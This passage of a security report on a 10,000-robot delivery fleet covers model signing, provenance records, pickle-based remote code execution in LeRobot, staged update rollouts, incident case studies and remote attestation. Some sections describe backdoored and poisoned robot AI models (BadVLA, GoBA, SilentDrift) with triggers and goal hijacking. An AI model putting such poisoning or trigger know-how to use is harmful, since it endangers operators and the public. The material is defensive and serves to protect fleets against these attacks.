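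The manifest should cover more than the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a publisher signs the weights but leaves the templates and surrounding code unsigned. On a delivery robot, a settings file might set how many centimetres one unit of the model's output represents. Anyone who can edit that number can change how the robot drives without altering the weights.

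Compression creates another gap in checking a model. Makers often quantise a model, storing each weight in fewer bits so that it fits on a smaller computer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 popular collections of compressed language models. None recorded enough detail for an outsider to repeat the compression and get an identical file. When the researchers supplied two missing settings for four of the collections, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly, so the obstacle is mostly poor record-keeping. A robot maker should sign the compressed file that its robots run and keep the settings that produced it.

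These settings belong in a provenance record, a signed account of how someone made a file. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), SLSA, a standard for such records, requires them to list who built the file, the instructions and settings used, and the hashes of every input. For a model, the inputs include the base model and the training data, and *Sentry* (2025) proposes signing datasets as well as models. The record can't show that a dataset is clean, but if someone later finds poisoned data in it, the maker can look up every model trained on it.

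Signing a model helps only if the robot checks the signature. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking those signatures at download is still a manual step.

### LeRobot and data that runs code

An attacker can also use a model file, or a message to a model, to attack the computer that loads it. Programs serialise data (turn it into a string of bytes) to store or send it. Pickle, a common Python format for this, can include instructions that run as soon as a program loads the data.

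LeRobot, an open-source robotics platform from the AI company Hugging Face, had this weakness in the feature that lets a robot use a model on another computer. The robot sends camera images to a server, which sends back movements. The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that the robot and the server both loaded pickled data from a connection with no login or encryption. Anyone who could reach the server over the network could run code on it. The flaw, CVE-2026-25874, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Signing the model would not have prevented this, because the dangerous data came in live messages, not in the model file.

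The security firm SecureLayer7 notes that Hugging Face itself created a safer format, safetensors, to solve this problem. A safetensors file holds arrays of numbers and a description of them, with no instructions to run. The proposed fix for LeRobot replaces pickle with safetensors and JSON, a plain text format.

OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) lists versions up to 0.5.1 as affected, while Positive Technologies' *Lerobot · Lerobot · CVE-2026-25874* lists everything before 0.6.0. This suggests that 0.6.0 is the fixed version, but an operator should confirm that the installed copy no longer loads pickled data from the network. Changing the data format doesn't add a login or encryption, and without those a stranger might still be able to send the robot false movement commands.

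### Release tests and limits outside the model

Before a release, the maker can run the new model through simulated and real deliveries and compare it with the old one. If the new model completes 3,000 varied runs without a dangerous failure, the maker can be about 95% confident that its failure rate in similar conditions is below 0.1% (0.999^3000 is about 0.05). At 200,000 deliveries a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 200 dangerous failures daily, so the maker needs far more than 3,000 runs, most of them simulated.

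More test runs do little to detect a backdoor. The attacker chooses the trigger, and if no test scene contains it, a million runs will miss the backdoor just as 3,000 would. Testers can add odd objects, stickers and phrases to the scenes, which takes little effort and might catch a careless attacker.

Fixed limits on speed and force in the motor controllers, or in the gateway in front of them, are the more dependable protection because they apply to any model. The maker has to sign and update the firmware that enforces these limits separately from the model, so that a new model can't change them. Speed matters most, because a robot moving twice as fast hits with four times the energy.

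Limits like these would help a lot against BadVLA, which makes the robot move erratically, but less against GoBA, where each movement looks normal and only the goal is wrong. To detect a wrong goal, a separate program can compare the robot's position with its assigned route and send an alert if the robot strays more than, say, 20 metres. Neither the limits nor the route check would catch a robot that slowly carries a parcel to the wrong door on the right street.

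### One model release for 10,000 robots

Suppose the maker of the delivery company's robots is preparing model 12. The model has 3 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, so the file is about 1.5 GB and the whole fleet downloads 15 TB in total. The maker starts from another company's base model, checks the model's signature and records its hash. It then fine-tunes the model on 50,000 recordings from the fleet.

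If poisoning 1% of the data is enough, an attacker needs 500 recordings. One hacked robot could upload all of them. If the maker accepts at most five recordings from each robot, the attacker needs 100 robots. A worm could infect that many in a single depot, so the maker also needs a limit per depot. The maker can't rely on reviewers to spot the poisoned recordings, because *SilentDrift* (2026) describes a poisoned movement that drifts too smoothly for people to notice on video.

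After compressing the model, the maker tests the file that the robots will run, not the larger original. It signs one manifest covering the weights, settings and surrounding code, and adds the provenance record. It also lists the model in the same update metadata as its other software, so the same version and hardware checks apply. The maker then releases the model in stages, starting with a few robots.

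Each robot checks the signature and every hash before it opens any file, and accepts weights only in safetensors format. It then runs the model on a few stored images and compares the output with the expected movements, which catches a damaged file or a wrong setting.

| Question about model 12 | How the company answers it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who released it, and has anyone altered it? | The signature on the manifest | Whether the signers approved a bad model |
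| What went into it? | The provenance record | Whether the base model or the recordings contained a backdoor |
| Does it deliver parcels safely? | Tests of the compressed file | Rare failures, and anything set off by a trigger the tests lacked |
| How much harm could it do? | Limits in the motor controllers | Harm from slow, normal-looking movements |

Suppose the supplier announces six months later that its base model had a backdoor. The provenance record shows that models 9 to 12 were all built on that base, so going back to model 11 would not help. The company should keep a tested model built on a different base, even if it is slightly worse at delivering parcels, and be ready to release it under a new version number.

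## Rolling out updates without breaking the fleet

After model 12 passes its tests, the maker still has to decide, as with any update, how quickly to send it to 10,000 working robots. If the maker releases a security fix slowly, the last robots keep the flaw for longer. If it sends the fix to every robot at once, a single mistake can stop the whole fleet in the street. A good procedure reduces both risks, mostly by revealing mistakes while they affect only a few robots.

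### From the inventory to the last robot

A careful release has seven steps:

1. List every robot with its hardware, the software on each of its processors, its AI model and the date it last connected.
2. Install the update on test robots that cover every combination in the list. Cut the power halfway through one installation and the network halfway through another.
3. Divide the rest of the fleet into groups of increasing size, and wait between groups.
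4. Let a robot install the update only when it is parked, charging and carrying nothing, with enough power to finish the installation and to undo it.
5. Write the new version to a spare software slot, restart the robot and run health checks.
6. Have the robot return to the old version by itself if it fails a check or doesn't finish the checks in time.
7. Halt the release if too many robots fail, or if one does something dangerous.

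A dispatcher can send a charging robot out in the middle of an installation, so the fleet manager should take the robot out of service before installing an update.

The health checks also have to cover more than a successful start. Reaching the message broker shows that a robot's network connection works, but not that it can drive. The robot should also confirm that its cameras deliver images and that its motor controllers report the expected firmware, then brake from walking pace inside the depot. Some faults appear only on real deliveries, so the maker should also compare emergency stops per kilometre between updated robots and those not yet updated.

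### Two software slots and a version counter

A robot with two software slots keeps the old version intact while it tries the new one. Suppose a robot runs version 58 from slot A. It writes version 59 to slot B and sets the boot loader to start from there. If version 59 crashes, or freezes until a hardware timer restarts the robot, the boot loader counts a failed attempt, and after three failures it goes back to slot A. If version 59 does start, it has perhaps ten minutes to pass the health checks and confirm that it works. Otherwise the robot restarts with version 58, even if nobody can reach it over the network.

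The second slot takes up storage, and it may cover only the main computer. If the update also changed the motor firmware, the old software may not work with it. The maker has to restore the old firmware too, or make sure version 58 works with both firmware versions. Version 59 may also convert the robot's maps to a new format, so the robot should keep a copy of the maps in the old format.

Fallback means starting an older version, which protection against rollback attacks is supposed to prevent. Suppose version 59 fixes a flaw in the Bluetooth service, and the robot raises its version counter as soon as it installs the update. If version 59 then fails, secure boot blocks version 58 and the robot won't start. But if the counter never goes up, the robot has no protection against rollback.

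The maker can resolve this by raising the counter last, after both slots hold a version that the robot will still accept.

| Moment | Slot A | Slot B | Oldest version the robot will start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 58, running | 57 | 57 |
| Trial | 58 | 59, running | 57 |
| After two weeks without trouble | 59, copied from slot B | 59, running | 57 |
| Counter raised | 59 | 59, running | 59 |

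The second copy protects against a damaged file, but not against a mistake in version 59's code. If such a mistake turns up later, the maker has to release the older code, with the Bluetooth fix added, as version 60.

During the two weeks, an intruder who crashes version 59 three times can force the robot back to version 58 and its flaw. A robot that has fallen back should therefore stay parked with Bluetooth off until it receives another update. For an urgent fix, the maker might shorten the two weeks to two days.

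### What 300 healthy robots prove

Suppose the maker installs version 59 on 300 robots and none fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/300 = 1%

The update could therefore still disable about 100 of the 10,000 robots. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, or ten robots, the maker needs about 3,000 robots without a failure. These numbers suggest a plan in which each total is ten times the one before:

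| Group | Robots in the group | Total so far | 95% upper bound if none has failed | Same rate in 10,000 robots | Wait before the next group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 9.5% | 950 | 1 day |
| 2 | 270 | 300 | 1% | 100 | 2 days |
| 3 | 2,700 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 4 days |
| 4 | 7,000 | 10,000 | – | – | – |

Some robots will drop out for reasons unrelated to the update, such as a worn battery. If 0.2% normally fail to come back after a restart, the third group will have about five such failures even when the update is perfect. A rule that halts the release at 12 failures would stop a perfect update about once in 100 releases. But a single dangerous failure, such as a robot driving off during its health check, should be enough to halt the release.

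The bounds hold only if the test robots resemble the rest of the fleet, as a random sample would. Makers are often tempted to use the newest robots at the nearest depot, because engineers can reach them easily. If all 300 test robots have type A motor controllers, the test gives no information about the 4,000 robots with type B.

Even a random sample can miss a small group. Suppose 40 robots in a fleet of 10,000 have a replacement modem that the new software can't operate. A random sample of 300 has about a 30% chance of including none of them (0.97^40), and all 40 would then lose their connection when the update reached the rest of the fleet. The maker can avoid this by using the inventory to pick a few robots with each kind of modem.

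Picking robots from every group can still leave too few of each kind to detect some faults. If each of the 12 production years includes both types of motor controller, the fleet has 24 combinations, and a test group of 300 has about 12 robots for each. If none of those 12 fail, the upper bound on that combination's failure rate is 22%. The test would reveal a fault that disables every robot of one combination, but could easily miss one that disables a tenth of them. A two-day wait in June also won't show how the robots behave on ice.

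### CrowdStrike and the Jeep 4xe

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that run its protection software. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*). The file made the software look for a 21st input when the software supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing one crashed the computer.

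CrowdStrike's tests of this feature missed the fault. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the software never had to read that input. The first few files that customers received also used the wildcard, and they worked well on millions of computers for months. This gave CrowdStrike confidence in the feature, even though those files had never tested the part that was broken.

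CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released its program code in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but did neither for the smaller content files, which it treated as configuration data. The faulty content file was available for 78 minutes and crashed about 8.5 million computers. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of them first and watched for crashes, only about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since started releasing content files in stages too, with a waiting period after each stage. A robot maker should do the same for maps, settings and AI models, since a wrong speed setting can stop a fleet as effectively as a mistake in the code.

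Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike needed until 29 July to get about 99% of its Windows installations back online, and many needed someone at the keyboard. Robots with automatic fallback could have recovered by themselves if the fallback also reverted the faulty file.

On 10 October 2025, Jeep's maker, FCA US (part of Stellantis), sent an over-the-air update to Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. The update left some owners stranded and caused others to lose power while driving, according to Electrek. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) attributes the problem to incomplete communication between the unit that connects the car to the mobile network and the processor that controls the hybrid drive. That processor could reset while the car was moving. The update was for the communications unit, so a test of that unit alone might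 well have missed the danger.

FCA US recalled 24,238 vehicles. By 15 October it had 235 customer, field and service records that might relate to the fault, about one for every 100 vehicles recalled. If 1% of cars showed the fault within those few days, a first group of 300 cars in everyday use would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one that showed it. This estimate is rough because several records may describe the same car, some come from other countries, and some owners may not have complained. The recall report doesn't mention a staged release.

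FCA US opened its investigation on 14 October. That same day NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, phoned to report more than 200 complaints and online discussion of the problem among owners. Automatic reports of processor resets might have revealed the problem days earlier. FCA US knew of no crashes or injuries, and it prevented further losses of power with a change on its servers. On 23 October it told dealers to stop selling the affected cars (*New Safety Recall Advanced Communication*, 2025). It mailed interim letters to owners on 20 November, and the recall summary *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update* (2025) still lists the permanent remedy as under development.

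### How long a fix takes to reach the machines

An earlier Jeep case shows the danger of having no quick way to deliver a fix. In July 2015 *Wired* described how the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had taken control of a Jeep over the mobile phone network. They could affect the brakes, steering, throttle and ignition, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016).

FCA US had known about the weakness, which included an open communications port, since outside testers found it in January 2014, according to the company's chronology for the regulator (FCA US, 2015). New cars got the main fixes in July 2014, but owners of older cars had to wait until July 2015, 18 months after the discovery. The mobile carrier was able to block the port without any change to the cars. It tested the block in one market on 22 July 2015 and extended it nationwide the next day.

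FCA US then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Because it did not update them over the air, it mailed owners a USB drive and offered installation by a dealer, as FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) describes. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows how slowly the fix spread:

| Quarter | Vehicles remedied | Share of the recall |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
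| Fourth, 2015 | 967,732 | 68% |
| First, 2016 | 1,058,533 | 75% |
| Second, 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| Third, 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96% |
| First, 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% |

Nearly a third of the vehicles were still waiting for the software at the end of 2015, more than five months after it became available. The totals also include vehicles that were found on inspection to need no repair. NHTSA found no confirmed hacking in the records it reviewed, so the delay did no known harm. The carrier's block had also removed the long-range risk.

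Public figures on how quickly operators patch industrial robots are hard to find. Universal Robots, which makes factory robot arms, published a fix for CVE-2026-8153 on 11 May 2026. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, because anyone who can reach one of the controller's network services can run commands on the controller without logging in. Customers get the fixed version, 5.25.1, from the company's support site. CISA's *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026) lists the software as in use worldwide in critical manufacturing, but neither advisory gives the number of patched robots.

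A factory has good reasons to delay such an update. It may have to stop a production line, install the software on each arm, and check that the old programs and safety settings still work. If it does this only at a yearly shutdown, robots wait six months for a fix on average. In the meantime, Universal Robots recommends switching off the vulnerable service where nobody uses it, limiting it to trusted computers, and keeping the robots behind a firewall. TechRadar warns that without this separation, a compromised workstation inside the factory could take over nearby robot arms.

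For connected consumer robots, the maker may cause most of the delay. SharkNinja, for example, took 131 days to correct a rule in its own cloud account.

### Faster or slower release in 2026

Makers have many more flaws to fix in 2026. By mid-November, more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded that year, over twice as many as in all of 2025, and VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, but that amounts to about 1,400 out of 100,000.

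AI also helps attackers use a flaw sooner. ITPro's *'An evolution in threat actor capabilities'* describes a warning from US agencies about attackers who use AI-written scripts against Siemens industrial controllers, including ones with outdated software. In a separate experiment, researchers at the security firm Forescout used Claude to adapt an attack on a flaw known since 2021 for a different controller model. This took eight hours and 32 minutes and cost about $536 in AI use, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*. The researchers had to steer the model away from several dead ends, so the result doesn't show that a beginner could do the same. But a staged release lets anyone with a robot from the first group compare the old and new software to find the flaw, and the maker shouldn't assume that this will take attackers weeks.

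Machines that never get security fixes are in the most danger. In October 2026, attackers hit as many as 700 sites, mainly French supermarkets, through their refrigeration controllers. They raised the temperature to spoil food and, in some cases, started fires. A second wave in November affected at least 12 countries. The controllers were either too old to receive security updates or running outdated firmware, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Action After Danfoss Reveals Critical Flaw*.

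The main argument for releasing updates less often is that any update may contain a mistake. If each has a 0.5% chance of a serious fault, a maker that releases 12 a year has about a 6% chance of at least one bad update, while a maker that releases 52 has about a 23% chance. Smaller weekly updates may each be less risky, but each still has to pass the same tests, and hurried staff may skip some. In November 2026 the US director of national intelligence attributed an NSA outage to patching flaws that AI had found, according to the Associated Press. This is an official's explanation rather than a technical account, but the pressure to patch such flaws is real.

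The evidence mostly supports a staged release that takes about a week. In August 2026, Siemens disclosed a critical flaw affecting industrial devices that contain Node-RED, a visual programming tool. VulnCheck first caught an attacker exploiting it more than two months later, on 30 October (Help Net Security, *Attackers exploit critical Node-RED flaw to deploy Linux bot and backdoors (CVE-2026-58115)*, 2026). An operator that began a seven-day release when the fix came out would have finished long before then. The Jeep owners and the supermarkets waited months or years, so a few days between release groups would have made little difference to them.

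This reasoning fails for the roughly 23% of exploited flaws that attackers use on or before the day of disclosure. Suppose the maker can get an update to the last group in either seven days or one. If the chance of an attack is 0.1% a day, the six extra days add a risk of about 0.6%. Waiting is worthwhile if it has a 1% chance of revealing a serious fault in the update and that fault would do about as much harm as an attack. If attackers are already using the flaw, the daily chance might be 5%. The six days would then add a risk of about 26%, and the maker should finish within a day.

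The maker therefore needs an emergency schedule with the same four groups and shorter waits, for instance four, eight and 12 hours. The maker should never skip the first group, since a fault like CrowdStrike's would show up there within minutes. It can often reduce the danger sooner by switching off the vulnerable service, as the carrier did for Jeep. That change can also break something, so it should go to a few robots first.

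### What UN Regulation 156 requires

Many countries already regulate updates for road vehicles. *UN Regulation No 156*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), entered into force on 22 January 2021 and covers cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles whose software can change after approval. A robotaxi built as a passenger car is covered, but a small pavement robot probably isn't.

A manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its update management system. To get it, the manufacturer must show that it can identify the vehicles an update is for, compare the update with those vehicles' last known hardware and software, and work out which other systems the update might affect. It must also protect updates from tampering and record what each one changes.

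The UN regulation adds rules for updates over the air:

- After a failed or interrupted update, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state.
- The vehicle must have enough power for the update and for a possible recovery.
- If an update could affect safety, technical measures must ensure that the vehicle installs it only in a safe condition. If installing it during driving may be unsafe, the manufacturer must show how it will prevent the vehicle from being driven.
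- The manufacturer must be able to tell the user beforehand what the update is for, what it changes and how long it will take, and afterwards whether it succeeded.

These rules match much of the procedure for the delivery robots, but they don't require staged groups, a minimum number of test vehicles or a deadline for fixing a known flaw. The recovery rule applies only when an update fails or stops partway, so it doesn't cover an update like the 4xe's, which can install normally and cause trouble on the road later. The duty to identify affected systems is more relevant to that case, though the United States does not apply the regulation.

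The UN's vehicle forum has adopted an amendment on software identification numbers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, but it doesn't fill these gaps. The maker of a pavement robot can still use the regulation as a checklist, or follow ISO 24089, the closest standard according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. A buyer should ask for the missing parts in the contract: the size of the first group to receive an update, the rule for halting a release, and how many days the maker has to fix a flaw that attackers are already using.

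## Finding compromised robots and restoring them

An update can close a flaw, but it doesn't remove an intruder who has already exploited it. An intruder with root access may even block the update and make the robot report success. The delivery company therefore needs a way to find such robots and a way to restore them that doesn't rely on the software they are running.

### How an intruder stays after a restart or a reinstall

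Some malicious software, such as Mirai, exists only in a device's working memory and disappears when the device restarts. To keep access after a restart, an intruder has to change something that the robot loads when it starts. Secure boot stops the most direct changes, but it often doesn't cover settings files, and a changed setting can make a genuine program start a malicious one. Altered firmware in a modem or motor controller could also reinfect the main computer after a technician reinstalls its software. If the robot has two software slots, the technician has to clean both.

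A reinstall also leaves stolen credentials valid, so an intruder who copied the robot's key or a support technician's password can log in again. If the reinstalled software still has the old flaw, infected robots nearby can reinfect the robot, and a technician may have to clean it again.

### The KV botnet and the routers nobody updated

Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon hid their break-ins at US infrastructure companies behind hijacked routers in homes and small offices. *Routers Roasting on an Open Firewall*, by the network operator Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs, reports that this network, the KV botnet, had been active since at least February 2022. Nearly all the routers were Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received security fixes, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*.

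In December 2023, with a court's permission, the FBI deleted the malicious software from hundreds of these routers and blocked their connections to the botnet. It did this through the botnet's own control system, according to SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Rebuilding Botnet*. The government announced the operation on 31 January 2024 and urged owners to replace the routers, because the protection was temporary. Restarting a router would also have removed KV's software, which existed only in memory, but a restart removed the FBI's blocks too and did not fix the router's flaw.

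The hackers tried to retake the routers within days. Black Lotus Labs' *KV-botnet* describes them working for eight hours on 8 December and nearly ten the next day. They contacted 3,045 devices, including about a third of all the NetGear ProSAFE firewalls then online. Of these, 630 were in touch with the hackers' server on more than one day, which Black Lotus Labs takes as a reinfection rate of about 21%. Contact doesn't prove infection, so the true rate may be lower.

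Lumen blocked traffic to the hackers' servers, and the main part of the botnet largely died out. A sister group of devices called JDY, which scans the internet for targets, survived. It shrank from about 1,500 devices to 650 by mid-January 2024 but had more than 1,500 again by June 2026, according to Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation*. JDY once consisted of two Cisco models and now includes devices from at least seven manufacturers.

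Cyber Daily repeats an estimate by the firm SecurityScorecard that hackers may have compromised 30% of certain Cisco routers within 37 days. The figure is misleading as evidence of the revival because the period, 1 December 2023 to 7 January 2024, covers both the takedown and its aftermath. The growth of JDY is better evidence. An operator that cleans a robot without closing the flaw should expect attackers to return in the same way.

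### Remote attestation, step by step

The routers' owners had no easy way to tell that anything was wrong. A robot maker can build in remote attestation, in which a device sends a signed report of its software for a server to check. The IETF's RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), separates the device that reports, the verifier that judges the report and the service that acts on the verdict. In the delivery company these could be robot 4,217, an attestation server and the message broker. A check would go like this:

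1. When the maker builds version 60, it records the hash of every start-up component. These are the known-good values.
2. When the robot starts, each stage hashes the next one before running it and adds the result to a register in the robot's TPM, its security chip.
3. The attestation server sends the robot a challenge, a random number it has never used before.
4. The TPM signs the register's value together with the challenge, using a key that never leaves the chip.
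5. The server checks that the key belongs to robot 4,217, that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the register matches the known-good values.
6. The broker accepts the robot only if it passes.

Adding a hash to the register means computing

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the component)

where ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value. If an intruder has altered the boot loader, the stage before it has already added the altered loader's hash by the time the loader runs. To hide the change, the intruder would have to find further additions that bring the register back to the expected value, which is impractical with a good hash function. The challenge prevents the intruder from sending a report saved before the break-in.

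Attestation can also reveal genuine software that is out of date. If someone took over the director and hid version 58, a separate attestation server would still detect that robots were starting version 57. The maker should keep each robot's individual settings out of this register, because otherwise the server would need a separate set of known-good values for every robot. Without those settings, it needs about 48 sets for 24 combinations of production year and motor controller, with two releases in use.

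The report's main weakness is that it describes the software at start-up. If a robot last restarted 200 days ago, the signature is fresh but the measurement is 200 days old. KV's software would not have appeared in such a report. A nightly restart at the charger clears such software and renews the measurement, though the intruder can return the next day if the flaw has not been fixed.

Attestation also misses attacks that don't change the software. An attacker with a dispatcher's stolen login can send valid commands to a robot running unmodified software. Someone can also cover a camera, replace a distance sensor or transmit false satellite positions. The attestation report may leave out the motor controllers, or cover them only with data from the main computer, which an intruder with root access can falsify. The chip can also report the wrong firmware, as with the Caliptra flaw that let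 it report the original firmware after an intruder had replaced it.

### Comparing each robot with the rest of the fleet

Unusual behaviour is easier to notice in a fleet of identical robots doing similar work. Suppose robots of one model upload 200 MB a day on average, with a standard deviation of 30 MB, and the company investigates any robot above 290 MB. If the amounts follow a normal distribution, about 0.13% of healthy robots exceed that limit, or 13 a day in a fleet of 10,000. A robot that relays strangers' internet traffic would probably stand out, but one that sends a spy 20 MB of maps a day would not, unless the data went to a server that no other robot contacts.

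The company should take these figures from the mobile operator or the depot's network equipment, because an intruder with root access can falsify the robot's own count. To check motion, the company can compare the distance the robot's wheels covered with the distance its assigned jobs required. If a robot drove 9.4 km for jobs that needed 8 km, someone may have sent it elsewhere, or it may have detoured around roadworks.

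These comparisons work badly if an attacker compromises every robot at once, for instance through a malicious update, because then no robot differs from the others. The company also needs records from earlier months to compare against.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose intruders control 10 of the 10,000 robots. A detector catches 90% of compromised robots and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy ones.

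| | Compromised | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Alarms | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |

Only 9 of the 109 alarms, or about 8%, are real, even though the detector isn't especially bad. Healthy robots outnumber compromised ones 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. If the detector runs daily and each alarm takes 20 minutes to investigate, the false alarms alone add about 33 hours of work a day.

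If a second check on the 109 robots has the same error rates as the first detector and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it cuts the alarms to about eight real ones and one false one. But the two checks together miss about two of the ten compromised robots, where the first alone missed one. Independence is also hard to achieve. Two checks based on network traffic may both flag a healthy robot with a poor mobile connection, so the second should use different evidence, such as attestation or motion.

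A sudden rise in alarms at one depot can also be a sign of compromise. A depot with 500 healthy robots should produce about five false alarms a day. If the alarms occur independently, a day with 15 or more at any of the company's 20 depots would happen by chance only about once every seven months. A worm could cause such a rise, but so could a new software version that changes how robots use the network, so staff should check the release schedule before they close the depot.

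### Three attacks that disabled devices

Some attackers destroy the devices, which makes the attack obvious. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe lost their connection. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the network owner's account, traces the attack to a misconfigured VPN device. The attacker used it to reach the management network and send the modems legitimate commands that overwrote important data in their memory. According to CyberScoop, the attempts to log in had begun only the evening before.

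Viasat found no sign that the attacker had tampered with the modems' firmware or used the normal update process, so signed updates alone would not have prevented the attack. A factory reset could restore the modems, and some recovered through an over-the-air update. Viasat judged that replacing many of the others would be quicker, and it had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems by 30 March.

The attack also cut remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon. Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* reports that Enercon had to replace hardware in the turbines and that some wind farms switched to mobile links. After 26 days, 677 wind farms were back in contact and 618 were not, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online* reports that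 more than 95% of the turbines were not reconnected until 19 April, 54 days after the attack.

In October 2023, an attacker disabled home routers used by customers of Windstream, a US internet provider. Techdirt's *Mysterious Malware Attack Destroys 600 Routers On One ISP In 72 Hours* (2024) gives the number as more than 600,000, although its headline says 600. Black Lotus Labs' *The Pumpkin Eclipse* (2024) found that 49% of the provider's modems disappeared from internet scans within 72 hours. The lab suspects a weak password or an exposed management page, but it doesn't know how the attacker got in and never recovered the destructive code.

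The figure of 600,000 may be too high. A week after publishing, Black Lotus Labs added that the attack had mainly affected routers made by ActionTec, and that other models may have disappeared because the provider was limiting the damage. It had seen about 179,000 addresses with ActionTec routers disappear between 27 and 28 October. The damaged routers were beyond repair, and customers had to wait for new ones. The malicious software that the attacker used for access existed only in memory, which shows that an infection can do permanent damage even if a restart would remove it.

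On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, each site's firewall had a remote login that was open to the internet and required no second factor. Many devices behind these firewalls still had factory passwords. The attackers loaded corrupted firmware onto some controllers, which then restarted endlessly, and deleted the files on others. Newer versions of the Hitachi controllers could check firmware signatures, but nobody had switched this feature on.

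The farms kept producing electricity, though grid operators lost remote control of them. Technicians could repair some controllers, but others were too badly damaged to restore on site, according to an executive at the security firm Dragos quoted in SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid*.

The same attackers also reached a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how they entered the private mobile network linking the grid operator's sites from a wind farm's router and found a controller at the heating plant that still had its factory password. The network let any device connect to any other, a setting that CERT Polska found was common in Poland. If the delivery robots' SIM cards connected them to such a network, an intruder on one robot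 could try to attack robots in every city. The company should ask its mobile operator to block connections between robots.

After exploring the plant's network for a week, the attackers stopped several controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine. Staff first suspected a contractor's mistake. They began repairs at about 7:30 a.m., but the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10. Resetting the controllers and loading backups kept the outage short, and customers didn't lose their heating. But the resets also erased the controllers' logs, so investigators had to reconstruct much of the attackers' route from the mobile operator's records.

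### From isolation to readmission

The plant's staff had good reason to hurry in midwinter, but a delivery company usually has time to work in a safer order. Once a suspect robot has parked, staff cut it off from everything except a recovery server. The broker closes the robot's connection, the mobile operator restricts its SIM card, and someone moves it out of radio range of the other robots.

Before anyone restarts the robot, a technician copies its memory and then its storage. Doing this for every robot would take too long after a large attack, so the company might examine a random sample and clean the rest. The sample shouldn't be too small. If a fifth of the infected robots carry a second piece of malicious software, a sample of five has about a one-in-three chance of missing it, and a sample of ten has about an 11% chance.

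Reinstallation has to start from code the intruder couldn't change. NIST's SP 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2018), describes how makers should protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect changes that happen anyway, and recover from them. To recover, a robot needs a small program and a trusted source of firmware, neither of which its ordinary software can alter. The program should restore the firmware on every processor that accepts updates, because restoring only the main computer would leave an altered motor controller in place.

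Staff replace the robot's credentials only after the reinstallation, because an intruder still on the robot before then could copy or use the new ones. They also cancel any staff logins used on the robot while it was compromised. The robot must then pass attestation while running a software version that fixes the original flaw. If a worm caused the infection, the company should clean the whole depot before switching the radios back on.

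### Forcing a compromised robot to accept repairs

An intruder with root access can ignore an order to reinstall the firmware. *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (Xu, Huber and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with a recovery system called CIDER. A protected timer on the device counts down to a forced restart, which the company's server can postpone by sending a signed ticket that the intruder can't forge. To recover the device, the company stops sending tickets. When the timer runs out, the device restarts, and protected code installs the repaired firmware before anything the intruder has changed can run.

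The team built CIDER on three circuit boards, from a cheap microcontroller board to a small Linux computer, and found that it generally had a negligible effect on performance. Unlike these boards, a robot may be moving when it restarts. If a ticket lasts 15 minutes, a 15-minute network failure restarts all 10,000 robots, including those on crossings. If it lasts 24 hours, an intruder can keep control for up to a day after the company decides to act. A robot maker could use a long ticket and have the timer order a controlled stop through the motor gateway before the restart.

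Without forced recovery, somebody has to visit every robot. If 25 technicians each repair ten robots a day, a fleet of 10,000 takes

10,000 / (25 × 10) = 40 working days

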